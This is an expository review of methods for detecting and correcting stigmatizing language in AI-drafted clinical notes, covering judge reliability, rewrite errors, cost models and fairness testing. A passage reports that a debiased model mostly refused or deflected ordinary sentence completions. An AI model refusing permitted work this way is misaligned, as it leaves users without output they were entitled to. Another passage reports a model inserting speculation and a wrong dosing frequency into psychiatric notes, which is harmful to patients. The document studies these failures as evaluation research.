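In Raheem's experiments, GPT-4o-mini both guides the writing and grades the result. Sequential revises a word until GPT-4o-mini accepts it, so a high final score from the same model is partly guaranteed. GPT-4o-mini is also one of the four writing models, and Raheem acknowledges that it may favor its own writing. Raheem reports no human ratings. The BBQ results of Kim and colleagues are more trustworthy in this respect because the questions have known answers. GPT-4 and other automatic scorers grade FairSteer's open-ended results, but they are at least separate from the probe that triggers the steering.

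Hall and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini against human labels on a similar task. Three of the researchers labeled reasoning steps as biased or unbiased, and the model agreed with them on 75% of steps, while they agreed with each other on 88%. The model's 75% is only about 8 points above chance, because it labeled 79% of all steps unbiased, and two raters who each did so at random would agree about 67% of the time. A newer judge, GPT-5.4-mini, did better in *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), agreeing with two human annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other. But that test had only 150 responses, and the annotators were again members of the research team.

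The largest independent comparison is *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), which collected stories from 23 recent models and found about 1,580 associations between characteristics, such as one between high income and being Jewish. A panel of 247 people in the United Kingdom and the models that had written the stories rated how harmful these associations were. The people's and models' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.62. The models rated stereotypes about age, religion, immigration status, education and income as less harmful than people did, and stereotypes about gender as more harmful. Raheem's procedures similarly worked well for gender and less well for social class. A judge that underestimates harm to poor or elderly patients would leave some demeaning text about them unchanged, and if it also graded the result, the score would not reflect this failure.

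Human ratings have problems too. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), people's ratings broadly followed the judge's but covered a narrower range, and individual raters often disagreed about the same item. A hospital testing one of these methods should therefore average several ratings of each note, including patients' ratings, and have clinicians check separately whether the steered version has lost any facts.

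## Correcting a finished draft

Once a draft is complete, a detector can see whether "difficult" described the patient or the intubation, so it has much less guessing to do than during generation. The program then has to change the wording without changing the medical content. A full correction has five steps:

1. Run a detector on the whole text.
2. Locate the passage that caused the flag.
3. Rewrite that passage and leave the rest alone.
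4. Compare the two versions to make sure that the clinical facts survive.
5. Check the new version for bias.

The last step can catch a failed rewrite, such as one that replaces "noncompliant" with "nonadherent". It will rarely catch a passage the first step missed unless it uses a different detector, because the same detector tends to miss the same text twice.

The fourth step matters partly because many flags are false alarms. The hypothetical detector from the beginning flagged 285 of 4,000 notes, 195 of them wrongly. If rewriting introduced a factual error into 5% of the flagged notes, about 14 notes would contain a new error, and about 10 of those would have needed no correction.

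### Keeping the facts

One of the notes that Huang and colleagues wrote for their experiment describes a man with cirrhosis, a liver disease that often causes fluid to build up. He takes diuretics to remove the fluid. In the stigmatizing version, he "has been intermittently noncompliant with his diuretics because of 'trouble' getting to the pharmacy". A good rewrite would be "He has missed some doses of his diuretics because he had trouble getting to the pharmacy."

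| Original | Rewrite | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| intermittently | some doses | The next doctor still knows that he took the other doses. |
| noncompliant | missed | The missed doses stay and the blame goes. |
| his diuretics | his diuretics | Nothing changes. |
| because of "trouble" | because he had trouble | The reason stays, without the quotation marks that cast doubt on it. |

The reason is as important as the missed doses, because home delivery might solve this man's problem and a higher dose would not.

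A polite version can lose information, as the two sentences about the patient with sickle cell disease show. The stigmatizing one is "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early", and the neutral one is "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed". The researchers wrote the neutral version first, so they didn't mean it as a correction, and it would be a poor one. It changes "frequently" to "sometimes", leaves out that he runs out early, and adds a medical need that the stigmatizing version doesn't establish. "He often takes more oxycodone than prescribed and runs out early" keeps the facts.

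Huang and colleagues also tested rewriting as a remedy. They gave each model definitions of doubt, blame and maligning, and told it to paraphrase the note, keep all objective information and add nothing. The model then chose a treatment based on its own rewrite. This helped less than additional reasoning did, and it hardly improved the model's attitude toward the patient. They conclude that models have trouble recognizing stigmatizing language even though it influences them. That may be right, but a faithful rewrite would still mention frequent overuse, which the neutral note does not, so even a perfect rewrite might not restore the original decision.

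### Replacement rules and new sentences

The simplest rewriter is a table of replacements, such as "substance misuse" for "substance abuse", a change made in the templates of New York's public hospitals. This is safe for a fixed phrase. But Gogia and colleagues point out that a word search doesn't distinguish "substance abuse" from "domestic abuse", so a program that replaced every "abuse" with "misuse" would sometimes write "domestic misuse".

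*Identifying and Reducing Stigmatizing Language in Home Health Care* (2025) describes a plan for a correction system called ENGAGE. The team plans to compare replacement rules with two more flexible methods. The first, "delete, retrieve, and generate", removes the offending words, finds a similar sentence with acceptable wording and uses it as a guide for a new one. The second uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to write the new sentence directly. The team also plans to interview nurses and patients about which terms to avoid, since the two groups may disagree.

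### Teaching a model to revise its own answer

A model can also revise its own text. *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) adapts five exercises that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people, writing each as three steps. In stereotype replacement, for example, the model identifies a stereotype, explains why it may be wrong and substitutes a fairer statement. In individuation, it focuses on the particular person instead of the group, looks for details about that person and adjusts its judgment. The other exercises are imagining someone who contradicts the stereotype, taking the person's perspective, and recalling a positive meeting with a member of the group.

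The researchers taught the model these steps in three ways. They put the steps in the prompt, fine-tuned the model on 500 artificial examples of biased statements with worked corrections (plus 100 ordinary instructions), or asked for a revision. For a revision, the model first answers normally, then receives the question, its answer and the three steps, with a request to remove any bias. Revision requires no training, but the team also tried combining it with fine-tuning.

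The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B with no worked examples in the prompt. Each number is the distance from an unbiased score, in percentage points. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet measure whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences, and WinoBias and WinoGender measure whether it relies on stereotypes to match pronouns to jobs.

| Test | No correction | Fine-tuning | Revision | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
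| CrowS-Pairs | 15.2 | 14.2 | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| StereoSet | 8.3 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | 7.4 | 4.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| BBQ, clear questions | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| WinoBias | 27.7 | 26.1 | 12.0 | 9.0 |
| WinoGender | 19.2 | 22.5 | 15.8 | 14.2 |

Revision produced most of the improvement, and fine-tuning alone achieved little. The improvement from revision alone was statistically clear on four of the six measures, but not on WinoGender or the unambiguous BBQ questions. Accuracy on general reasoning questions did not fall. On CrowS-Pairs, revision slightly overshot an even split, reducing how often the model preferred the stereotyped sentence from 65% to 46%.

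Correcting a finished draft roughly doubles the response time, because the model runs twice. With answers limited to 64 tokens, the average rose from 2.7 to 5.5 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B and from 8.6 to 17.3 seconds for the slowest of the three models. The method revises every answer, unlike adaptive triggering, which intervenes only when evidence of bias has accumulated. A hospital that revised only flagged drafts would wait longer only for those.

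Most of these tests compare the probabilities of fixed sentences or answers, but a clinical draft is free text. Raj and colleagues also had Llama 3.1 8B complete sentences about people from different groups, and revision made much less difference in that test. An automatic classifier rated 10.7% of the completions as negative toward the person before revision and 10.3% after. The share fell from 20.9% to 13.1% in sentences about how others regarded the person, but rose from 0.5% to 7.5% in sentences about jobs.

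A second free-text test, with 50 completions per method, shows that correction can make text useless. GPT-5.5 scored the harm in each completion from 0 to 6, and fine-tuning combined with revision lowered the average from 0.96 to 0.10. But the score for refusing or deflecting rose from 0.10 to 1.94 out of 2, and the score for respectful, specific content fell from 1.66 to 0.14, because the model had mostly stopped completing the sentences. Revision alone avoided most of this but reduced harm only to 0.76. Raj and colleagues suggest that their method preserves reasoning because it doesn't teach the model to be vague or to refuse. This test is evidence against that explanation, at least for the combined method.

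Some of the exercises are also unsuitable for medical records because they ask the model to invent details. In one published example, the revised sentence describes a gay person as "a unique individual I had met" and adds invented praise for the person's intelligence and talent. Individuation suits clinical notes better, provided that every detail comes from the patient's record.

### Rewriting real notes

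In a 2025 study led by Zhihong Zhang and summarized by Columbia Nursing, ChatGPT looked for stigmatizing language in 140 clinical notes from two urban hospitals and rewrote what it found. The rewrites scored between 2.7 and 3.0 out of 3 for being respectful and medically accurate. ChatGPT found only about half of the stigmatizing language, though it did better with expressions of doubt. The notes contained two instances on average, so a typical note would still contain about one even if every rewrite were perfect.

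High average scores don't rule out dangerous mistakes. If one rewrite in 30 scored 0 and the others scored 3, the average would be 2.9.

Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues (2026), in *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, looked for such mistakes directly. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 63 notes from a German psychiatric service in empathetic language that patients could easily understand. The prompt allowed only information and judgments that the original stated explicitly. Psychiatrists then compared the two versions and found 134 errors in 20 randomly chosen notes, or 6.7 per note.

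Speculation was the most common kind of error, with 55 instances in 19 of the 20 notes. For example, one psychiatrist recorded that a patient's primary care doctor was going on vacation, and the model added that this "may impact their ongoing care". Other errors were more dangerous. A prescription for the antidepressant escitalopram included "n3", a package size, which the model turned into "three times a day". The model also changed "No suicidality" to say that the patient expressed no suicidal thoughts, although the original term also covers intentions and behavior. The researchers report no omissions, but this is arguably one, which they counted under another heading.

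A program that compared drugs, doses and negations would probably catch the escitalopram error, because the original gives no frequency. It would have more trouble with a psychiatrist's note that a patient's urge to punish themselves was gone, with "no more taking Paracetamol". The psychiatrist meant that the patient had stopped using the drug for self-harm. The model wrote that the patient was no longer taking paracetamol, which was literally true, but a reader might think that the patient had stopped a prescribed treatment.

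These error rates probably overstate the risk of a careful correction today. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and the original notes were short and full of abbreviations that the team had translated from German. The psychiatrists agreed only moderately about what counted as an error. More importantly, the model rewrote entire notes and made them 39% longer on average, whereas a program that replaced only a demeaning phrase would not have changed the escitalopram prescription.

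### What clinicians change in AI drafts

Hospitals usually expect a clinician to correct an AI draft before signing it. Zhou and colleagues studied these corrections at the University of California, Irvine, where outpatient clinics tried two commercial programs that turn a recorded conversation into sections of a note. They compared 66,297 drafts with the versions clinicians finalized, searching both with the same list of stigmatizing terms. The share of sections with at least one term rose from 21.4% in the drafts to 24.0% in the final versions. Edits removed 4,014 terms and added 7,253 mentions. The researchers conclude that clinicians' edits can add more stigmatizing language than they remove.

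The numbers look less damning when broken down by what the draft contained:

| | No term in final version | Term in final version |
|---|---|---|
| No term in draft | 48,016 | 4,074 |
| Term in draft | 2,371 | 11,836 |

Clinicians removed every stigmatizing term from 17% of the sections that contained one and added a term to 8% of the sections that did not. The total number of sections with a term still rose because sections without one were almost four times as common. Some of these changes would be expected even if clinicians had reworded the drafts without thinking about stigma.

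The word list is a more serious problem. The usually harmless words "control" and "believes" made up 52% of all matches in the drafts, so 21.4% is a poor estimate of how many drafts demean a patient. But these words don't explain the increase, because both became less common after editing. The published counts allow a rough breakdown:

| Term | Drafts | Final versions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
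| "Control" and "believes" | 10,375 | 9,655 | −720 |
| "States" | 360 | 1,674 | +1,314 |
| "Apparently" | at most 38 | 1,148 | at least +1,110 |
| All other terms | about 9,100 | 10,639 | about +1,500 |
| Total | 19,877 | 23,116 | +3,239 |

"States" and "apparently" account for about three quarters of the net increase. "Apparently" can cast doubt on a patient, but it can also mean that the clinician has the information second-hand. "The patient states" is a common way to report what someone said, and the programs may simply use another verb more often.

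Without these four words, matches still rose by about 16%, but many of the remaining ones are ambiguous too. "Failure" may refer to a heart, "uncontrolled" to diabetes, and "declined" to a vaccine. The clearest evidence against the clinicians is that they added "refused" 109 times and removed it 12 times, and added "unreliable" 13 times and "poor historian" 11 times, but these numbers are much smaller. They also removed "drunk" 13 times. Someone would have to read a sample of the edits in context to know whether the final notes were more demeaning than the drafts.

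In the study, 26% of the final sections that contained a listed term had none in the AI's draft, so a detector that ran before the clinician's edits could not have flagged them. A hospital should therefore check the text again just before the clinician signs it.

The study shows much less about how well people can remove stigmatizing language when they try, because the clinicians were doing ordinary editing with no suspicious phrases highlighted. The researchers did not compare patient groups, or compare the edited notes with notes written without AI, so the clinicians might have used more of these terms if they had started from a blank page. They also excluded 32,034 pairs with an empty final section, which may include drafts that clinicians rejected. A randomized trial could answer the main question by showing flags to only some clinicians and having readers judge the final notes without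 knowing which group wrote them.

### When the fault is in the proportions

Some bias is visible only across many texts. OLMo-7B-Instruct, for example, overrepresented women among the fictional multiple sclerosis patients it generated. A program that corrects one text at a time would miss this bias because no individual patient description is wrong.

*Counting Worlds Branching Time Semantics for post-hoc Bias Mitigation in generative AI* (Buda, Primiero and colleagues, 2026) describes a formal logic for correcting bias in a series of outputs. It represents the possible series as a tree that splits at each output into one branch for each possible value of a characteristic. Six requests for a picture of an engineer, each producing a man or a woman, give 64 (2⁶) possible series, of which 20 contain three men and three women. Formulas in the logic express whether the series so far has the intended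 proportions, how likely it is to have them later, and how many outputs someone would have to remove to restore them.

The probability of ending with the intended proportions is

P = continuations that reach the target / all possible continuations

Suppose the first four pictures show two men and two women. The last two can turn out in four ways, and two of these (man then woman, or woman then man) give a balanced series, so P is ½. This calculation treats every branch as equally likely. If the model draws a man 75% of the time, the probability of a balanced series is 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.375. Buda and colleagues plan to weight the branches by their probability in later work.

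Their method of correction is to remove outputs from the overrepresented group. If twelve pictures show nine men and three women, the largest balanced set has three of each, and the other six men have to go. More generally, if the scarce group has m outputs and the other group should have a share q, the largest set with the right proportions has this size:

size = m / (1 − q)

Suppose 6 of 100 invented patients with multiple sclerosis are men, and the target is 76% women, as among real patients. The 6 men must then make up 24% of the patients kept, so the program can keep only 6 / 0.24, or 25, patients. It keeps the 6 men and 19 of the women and discards the other 75 patients. Correcting a strong imbalance this way therefore wastes most of the output. The user also has to choose the target. For a disease, the share among real patients is usually the sensible choice, while Buda and colleagues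 aim for equal numbers of male and female engineers.

A program can start removing outputs before the series is complete. In the example with twelve pictures, it can discard every picture of a man after the third. But setting that limit requires knowing in advance that only three women will appear. A real system would not know this. It could instead keep generating pictures until it had enough women.

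The paper works through only this small example, and software for real systems is still in development. Removing notes is reasonable when the patients are invented for teaching cases or test data, since no particular note is needed. A hospital can't discard real patients' notes to balance its records. If demeaning wording is more common in notes about one group, the hospital has to rewrite the affected passages or change the model that produces them.

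## Choosing when to intervene

Whether a program should check a draft during generation or only once it is complete depends on five costs: missed bias, false interventions, delay, biased text that someone has already read, and lost clinical content. The expected cost per draft is

cost = π(1 − t)M + (1 − π)fF + W + πteS + [πt + (1 − π)f]ℓL

Here π is the share of drafts that are biased, t is the detector's true positive rate and f is its false positive rate. The other terms are:

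- M is the cost of a miss, including the harm when clinicians copy the wording into later notes.
- F is the cost of interrupting or rewriting an unbiased draft.
- W is the cost of the delay that the check adds to each draft.
- S is the cost when someone reads biased text before the program corrects it, and e is the share of corrected drafts in which this happens.
- L is the cost of losing or distorting a clinical fact, and ℓ is the chance that an intervention does so.

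People also read the biased drafts that the detector misses, but M already covers that harm. S should normally be smaller than M because a correction still protects later readers. The last term applies to every intervention, justified or not, and should also cover drafts that the model never finishes. In one model that Kim and colleagues tested, 8.5% of clear questions ended without an answer when there was an intervention, compared with 4.5% when there wasn't, although the intervention may not have caused the whole difference.

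Formulas of this kind are common where waiting brings more information. *Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Cost Regimes* (2026) adds a penalty for wrong classification to a penalty that grows with time. *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* (2026) describes a contest to detect depression from people's writing, which arrives in rounds. The penalty is 1 for a missed case and 0.13 for a false alarm, while the penalty for a late alert jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 around round 50. In a streamed chat, the deadline is much earlier, because the harm begins when the words appear.

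### A worked comparison

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 drafts are biased. An early check has a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10, so it misses 20 biased drafts and wrongly interrupts 90 others. A full-draft check has rates of 0.90 and 0.05, so it misses 10 and wrongly changes 45. Let a false intervention cost 1, a miss 5 and a lost fact 10, and let 5% of interventions lose a fact. (All these numbers are invented.)

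| Cost | Early check | Full-draft check, text shown at once | Full-draft check, text held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed bias | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| False interventions | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| Lost facts | 85 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| Biased text already read | 0 | 90 × S | 0 |
| Delay | 0 | 0 | 1,000 × W |
| Total | 275 | 162.5 + 90S | 162.5 + 1,000W |

If the program shows text immediately, the early check is better when S exceeds 1.25 (112.5 / 90), a quarter of the penalty for a miss. If the program holds the text back, the full-draft check remains better as long as the penalty for the delay is less than 0.11 per draft, about a ninth of the penalty for a false intervention.

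The table applies only if the early check always acts before the biased words appear. If readers have already seen the words in half of the 80 drafts the check catches, S must exceed 2.25.

Early intervention is also harder to justify when bias is rare, because false interventions then outnumber the readers it protects. With the same error rates, S must exceed 3.75 if 1 draft in 40 is biased, but only 0.58 if half are. Published estimates for clinical notes span this range, so a hospital needs to estimate how often its own drafts are biased.

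Waiting for more information was also the better choice in a medical example from *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026). The expected loss from wrong decisions about a needle sample fell from 0.154 after the first stage of review to 0.142 after the second and 0.086 after the third. The last stage was worth adding under the example's illustrative costs. The second stage brought little improvement, so a check halfway through a draft might add delay without being much more accurate than an earlier one.

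### When holding text back removes the advantage

If nobody can read a draft before it is complete, an early check protects readers no better than a full-draft check, and it may not save time. In the simulations of Yu and colleagues, one check after completion added 36 milliseconds, the same as their buffered sentence checks at most speeds. The main drawback of waiting for the full draft is the delay before the reader sees the first words. At 80 tokens per second, a 160-token answer takes 2 seconds to write and a 1,000-token note takes 12.5 seconds. A patient in a chat would notice a wait that long, but a clinician who opens the note an hour later would not.

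Early detection can still save computation when the system abandons an unsafe answer. SentGuard stopped such answers an average of 64 to 451 tokens before the end, depending on the test set.

A more important advantage is that stopping biased text early can keep it from influencing what the model writes next. In *Self-Debias*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced models to begin their reasoning with a biased step, and accuracy fell in every model, by 11.6% in one case. In a clinical draft, a sentence that calls the patient unreliable might similarly lead the model to recommend weaker pain treatment later. Rewriting only that sentence would leave the recommendation unchanged, so after correcting an assessment, the program should have the model rewrite the plan too.

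### Direct comparisons of early and late intervention

The evidence on early versus late intervention comes from general safety tests, questions about stereotypes, and tasks for AI agents. None of the direct comparisons uses clinical text, and no published study appears to have tested both approaches on stigmatizing language with the same model and drafts.

Waiting for the complete answer seems to improve detection somewhat. Kavumba and colleagues compared two 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3Guard and found an average F1 of 0.836 for the one that reads complete answers and 0.804 for the streaming one. The gap is not inevitable, since a monitor that Li and colleagues trained for unfinished text did about as well as detectors that read complete answers.

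Feng and colleagues provide the closest comparison for correcting social bias. They found that models without special training did badly both when correcting themselves while writing and when correcting completed answers. After the forced biased step, models wrote a word such as "Wait" or "But" in 12% to 33% of cases, but they usually still gave a biased answer. Asking them to correct the completed answers made the results worse. Without any forced bias, asking four ordinary models to correct their answers lowered their average score on eight tests by 6.5 to 13.5 points.

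The comparison was uneven because only the late test included an instruction to self-correct, and the models then revised every answer, including the correct ones. Qwen3-8B had already answered 95.2% of the BBQ stereotype questions correctly, so revision could improve fewer than 5% of its answers but could make any of the others wrong. Its accuracy fell to 91.0%. Raj and colleagues, who gave models more specific steps for revision, reduced bias on most tests without harming general reasoning. The result is therefore better evidence about indiscriminate revision than about late correction.

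Feng and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on examples of biased reasoning and its correction. Its average score rose from 77.5 to 81.7, and revising completed answers added only 0.4. Most of the benefit came from better first answers. However, some of the training examples came from BBQ, which was also one of the tests.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, provide a rule for deciding whether to intervene at all. If p is the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it ruins, intervention helps when

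p > d / (r + d)

In tests with AI agents that answered questions or did household tasks in a simulation, a small model predicted failures very well, with an AUC of 0.94. It then either warned the agent or undid its last action. On the question-answering tasks, these interventions never improved the average success rate and sometimes reduced it by more than 25 percentage points. In the household tasks, where agents nearly always failed, they raised success by at most 2.8 points. Even perfect prediction would have gained no more than 8 points. Choosing among completed attempts had more potential, but it requires running the agent several times.

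In the worked comparison, p is 0.10 and r is at most 0.80, so d must stay below about 9%. The early check interrupts 10% of the unbiased drafts. If each of those interruptions spoiled the draft, the check would spoil 90 of every 1,000 drafts and repair at most 80.

The *SingProbe Technical Report* comes closer to clinical use by testing intervention on medical answers. Intervening during generation changed 25% of the erroneous answers to safe or uncertain ones, and about half of those became fully safe. It also made some safe answers worse. But the test concerned medical errors, not bias, and compared intervention with no intervention, so it doesn't show whether correcting the finished answers would have worked better.

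### Three uses

A live patient chat should avoid both showing biased language and keeping patients waiting. The program can hold a short answer for two seconds to check it in full. It can check and release a longer answer one sentence at a time, holding back a flagged sentence until a stronger classifier has judged it. If the classifier confirms the bias, the program should rewrite the sentence rather than block the answer, which may contain advice the patient needs. *CareGuardAI* (2026) describes a system that rates complete answers to patients for safety and hallucination before release. On 200 test cases, a version that revised nothing blocked 61% of the answers, while the full system blocked 0.5%. The program should show urgent advice immediately, such as an instruction to call an ambulance when a patient describes crushing chest pain.

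For a note that a clinician signs later, the full-draft check is clearly better, because it can run before anyone opens the note and the delay does almost no harm. The clinician is a reader too, so the check should finish before the draft appears on screen. It can highlight a phrase and suggest another, and a wrong suggestion does much less harm than a wrong automatic rewrite. After a second check just before signing, patients can start reading the note immediately. Sethi and colleagues point out that US law requires notes to be available to patients online in real time.

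When a hospital generates letters in a batch, nobody is waiting for them or reads them until they are sent. S and W are therefore close to zero, and the hospital can use its slowest and most accurate detector. In the worked comparison, the full-draft check flags 135 of 1,000 letters, which one person could review in four and a half hours at two minutes each. Letters often share a template, so reviewers should check that first, because a bad phrase or a bad correction in it would appear in every letter.

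### Combining several checks

A cascade can also start with a fast model instead of a word list, using the model's score to decide which text needs a slower check. Broyde and Joshi (2026) describe such a design for clinical assistants in *Multi-Tier Edge Triage*. A small model on the hospital's own server clears text with a low score, blocks text with a high score, and sends anything in between to a larger model in the cloud.

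They tested it on 1,000 artificial texts, half of which broke a rule about privacy, medical scope, reading level or the clinic's reputation. None of the rules concerned bias. The small model was 98.9% accurate and took 39 milliseconds, while the large one was 99.2% accurate and took 569 milliseconds. Together they reached 99.4% to 99.7% accuracy, although the large model checked only 1.9% to 6.2% of the texts. The combination worked well partly because the two models never made the same mistake. Detectors of stigmatizing language may share more mistakes, especially if they were trained on similar labels.

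Here is how the errors might add up for the same 1,000 drafts, again with invented numbers:

| Score on the fast check | Biased drafts | Unbiased drafts | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 9 | intervene |
| Middle | 50 | 171 | run the slow check |
| Low | 10 | 720 | accept |

If the slow check flags 90% of the biased drafts it receives and 5% of the unbiased ones, it adds 45 correct interventions and about 9 false ones. The whole system then finds 85 biased drafts, misses 15 and intervenes wrongly in 18. With the earlier weights, the total penalty is about 144 before counting delay and exposure, compared with 162.5 for the full-draft check alone. The slow check's error rates must be measured on drafts with middle scores, which are probably harder to judge than the rest.

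Suppose every draft the system has accepted goes through a final check. The check might find 8 of the 15 missed drafts, since it misses some of the same bias as the other detectors, and wrongly flag 5% of the 882 unbiased ones, or 44. Finding the 8 drafts would prevent 40 units of harm, but the false interventions would cause 44, so automatic rewriting at this stage would be a mistake. Highlighting the phrases for a clinician might still be worthwhile because a false highlight does less harm. In general, adding a layer that can start an intervention leads to more false interventions, while adding one that can cancel an intervention leads to more misses.

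### Setting thresholds on local data

A hospital can set a cutoff by having people label a sample of its own drafts, including some that no detector flagged, and calculating the total harm from errors at each cutoff. The sample should cover every type of note. At New York's public hospitals, Gogia and colleagues found stigmatizing wording concentrated in acute care notes and in those by social workers, counselors and psychologists, so a sample without these notes would make bias look rarer than it is.

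The table shows four cutoffs for an invented full-draft detector, with the same prices for false interventions and lost facts as before:

| Cutoff | Missed | False interventions | Total if a miss costs 5 | Total if a miss costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 140 | 278 | 266 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 45 | 162.5 | 132.5 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 18 | 167 | 107 |
| 0.8 | 45 | 4 | 258.5 | 123.5 |

The best cutoff is 0.4 if a miss is given a weight of 5, and 0.6 if it is given a weight of 2. Patients and clinicians should help set these weights, since they can't be determined from the data.

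The cutoff that scores best on one sample may do so by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore chose settings on one set of questions and kept them only if they also outperformed the default settings on a second set. They generated new answers for every setting, because an intervention changes what the model writes next. Replaying old scores shows how often a detector would fire, but not whether the final text would be better. Tuning raised one detector's overall score only from 76.2 to 77.0, and it didn't help the detector that misclassified true facts as stereotypes.

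Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 tasks, run with and without intervention, to estimate r and d. If only 10% of drafts are biased, 50 drafts would contain about five biased ones, too few to estimate r. A hospital could add drafts already known to be biased, estimate r and d separately, and use its ordinary rate of bias for p.

After launch, over-flagging is easiest to spot from the share of drafts that the detector flags. If it flags 30% of drafts and reviewers find bias in only 10%, at least two-thirds of the flags are wrong. With one model, the first check that Raheem added to save computation flagged 95.5% of words. At that rate, the check reduces calls to the writing model only if each full correction takes more than 22 additional calls.

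Other useful records are the flags that clinicians dismiss, sorted by term and type of note, and the text before and after each intervention. Clinicians may dismiss some flags out of habit, so a second person should review a sample of the dismissed flags. Comparing the text before and after an intervention can reveal changed doses, missing negations and unfinished drafts. None of these records reveals missed bias, so reviewers also need to read a random sample of unflagged drafts.

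## Testing reliability across patient groups

A detector can have a low overall error rate and still work badly for some groups of patients. If it misses more demeaning wording about older patients, their records may remain more demeaning than other people's even after the hospital installs it. If it wrongly flags more notes about one group, clinicians may describe those patients vaguely to avoid warnings, a risk that Chen and colleagues raise.

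A detector of demeaning wording doesn't compare the care that different drafts recommend, so equal error rates across patient groups wouldn't show that patients get equal treatment. A hospital therefore has to test the detector on labeled text for each group, and separately compare the care that the draft-writing model recommends for similar patients from different groups.

### Error rates by sex, age and race

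Chen and colleagues ran what they believe is the first fairness test of detectors for stigmatizing language in medical records. They used the 5,043 sentences that Harrigian and colleagues had labeled, and compared several ways of building a detector:

| Method | Labeled examples | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment (does the sentence imply the label "stigmatizing"?) | 0 | 0.723 |
| SetFit, a small classifier for scarce data | 32 | 0.802 |
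| Prompted language model | 0 | 0.858 |
| Prompted language model | 32 | 0.901 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3,543 | 0.931 |

The best prompt named the listed word and described five signs of stigma, such as doubt about the patient's honesty or an emphasis on the doctor's authority. When the prompts included no examples, five models had an average F1 of 0.838 with this prompt and 0.746 with a bare question. All the models were small and open, because the data's license bars researchers from sending the records to outside companies.

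The best prompted model, Llama 3, found 94% of the stigmatizing sentences, compared with 91% for the best fine-tuned model, RoBERTa. But the published precision implies that Llama 3 also flagged about 27% of the harmless sentences, while RoBERTa flagged about 9%.

The team then calculated error rates for each group. For sex, the gap is the difference between men and women. For age and race, it is the largest distance between any group's rate and the median of the groups. The table shows the average gap over five models of each kind:

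| Rate and method | Sex | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, fine-tuned | 0.037 | 0.077 | 0.046 |
| True positive rate, prompted with 32 examples | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| False positive rate, fine-tuned | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| False positive rate, prompted with 32 examples | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.011 |

The fine-tuned models were more accurate than the prompted models, but their error rates differed more between patient groups. RoBERTa had the highest F1 and the largest gap, a difference of 0.108 in the true positive rate between age groups. Among the fine-tuned models, the largest gaps in the true positive rate were 0.051 by sex and 0.064 by race, and the largest gaps in the false positive rate were 0.039 by sex and 0.043 by race. No prompted model had a gap above 0.015 in the true positive rate or 0.026 in the false positive rate.

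Chen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning favors groups with many training examples. Another possible explanation is that the labels differed by age group. Of the sentences about patients aged 26 to 50, 72% were labeled stigmatizing, compared with 55% for patients over 75. A fine-tuned model could learn to flag text more readily when it suggests a younger patient, while a prompted model is not exposed to these proportions.

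The prompted Llama's error rates differ little between patient groups, but a hospital that chose it for that reason would get a detector that wrongly flags about a quarter of harmless sentences in every group.

### How much of a gap is chance

Some of the gaps are imprecise because they are calculated from very few sentences. Of the 5,043 sentences, 125 are about Asian patients, and 69 of those are stigmatizing. A random test set of 1,000 sentences, the size the team used, therefore contains about 25 sentences about Asian patients, about 14 of them stigmatizing. Detecting one more or one fewer of those 14 changes the true positive rate for Asian patients by about 7 percentage points.

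The usual 95% margin of error for a rate p measured on n sentences is

margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

For a detector that finds 90% of stigmatizing sentences, this gives:

| Group | Stigmatizing sentences in the data | Expected in the test set | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,040 | 405 | ±3 points |
| Black | 676 | 134 | ±5 points |
| Other or unknown | 305 | 60 | ±8 points |
| Hispanic | 159 | 32 | ±10 points |
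| Asian | 69 | 14 | ±16 points |

The formula is only approximate for 14 sentences. The Wilson interval is more accurate, and it gives a range of 69% to 99% for the true detection rate of a detector that found 13 of them.

Even if a detector's true detection rate were 90% in every group, a rough calculation suggests that chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.08 for race, 0.04 for age and 0.02 for sex in one test set. Averaging over the team's ten random test sets would only roughly halve these gaps, because every set draws on the same 69 sentences.

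By this standard, the fine-tuned models' gap of 0.077 between age groups is probably real, since it is well above what chance would produce and all five models had a gap of at least 0.053. Their race gap of 0.046 could easily be due to chance. The prompted models' race gaps, between 0.006 and 0.015, are puzzlingly small, since even a perfectly fair detector would usually show larger ones. Someone should repeat the test on more sentences before a hospital relies on the finding that prompted models are fairer by race.

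The largest measured gap across patient groups tends to overstate the true one. Random errors in a simple difference can be positive or negative and cancel out over many tests, but the largest absolute gap is never below zero, so noise mostly pushes it up. The smallest group has the noisiest results, so it often produces the largest gap. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) demonstrates this overstatement mathematically and in simulations for every summary measure of this kind that it identifies.

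The bootstrap, a common way to estimate uncertainty, draws new test sets at random from the sentences in the old one and recalculates the gap each time. This doesn't solve the problem, because if the 14 sentences already contain a gap by chance, every new draw starts from that gap and adds more noise. Leaving out small groups would make the figures steadier, but nobody would check the detector for the patients it is most likely to fail.

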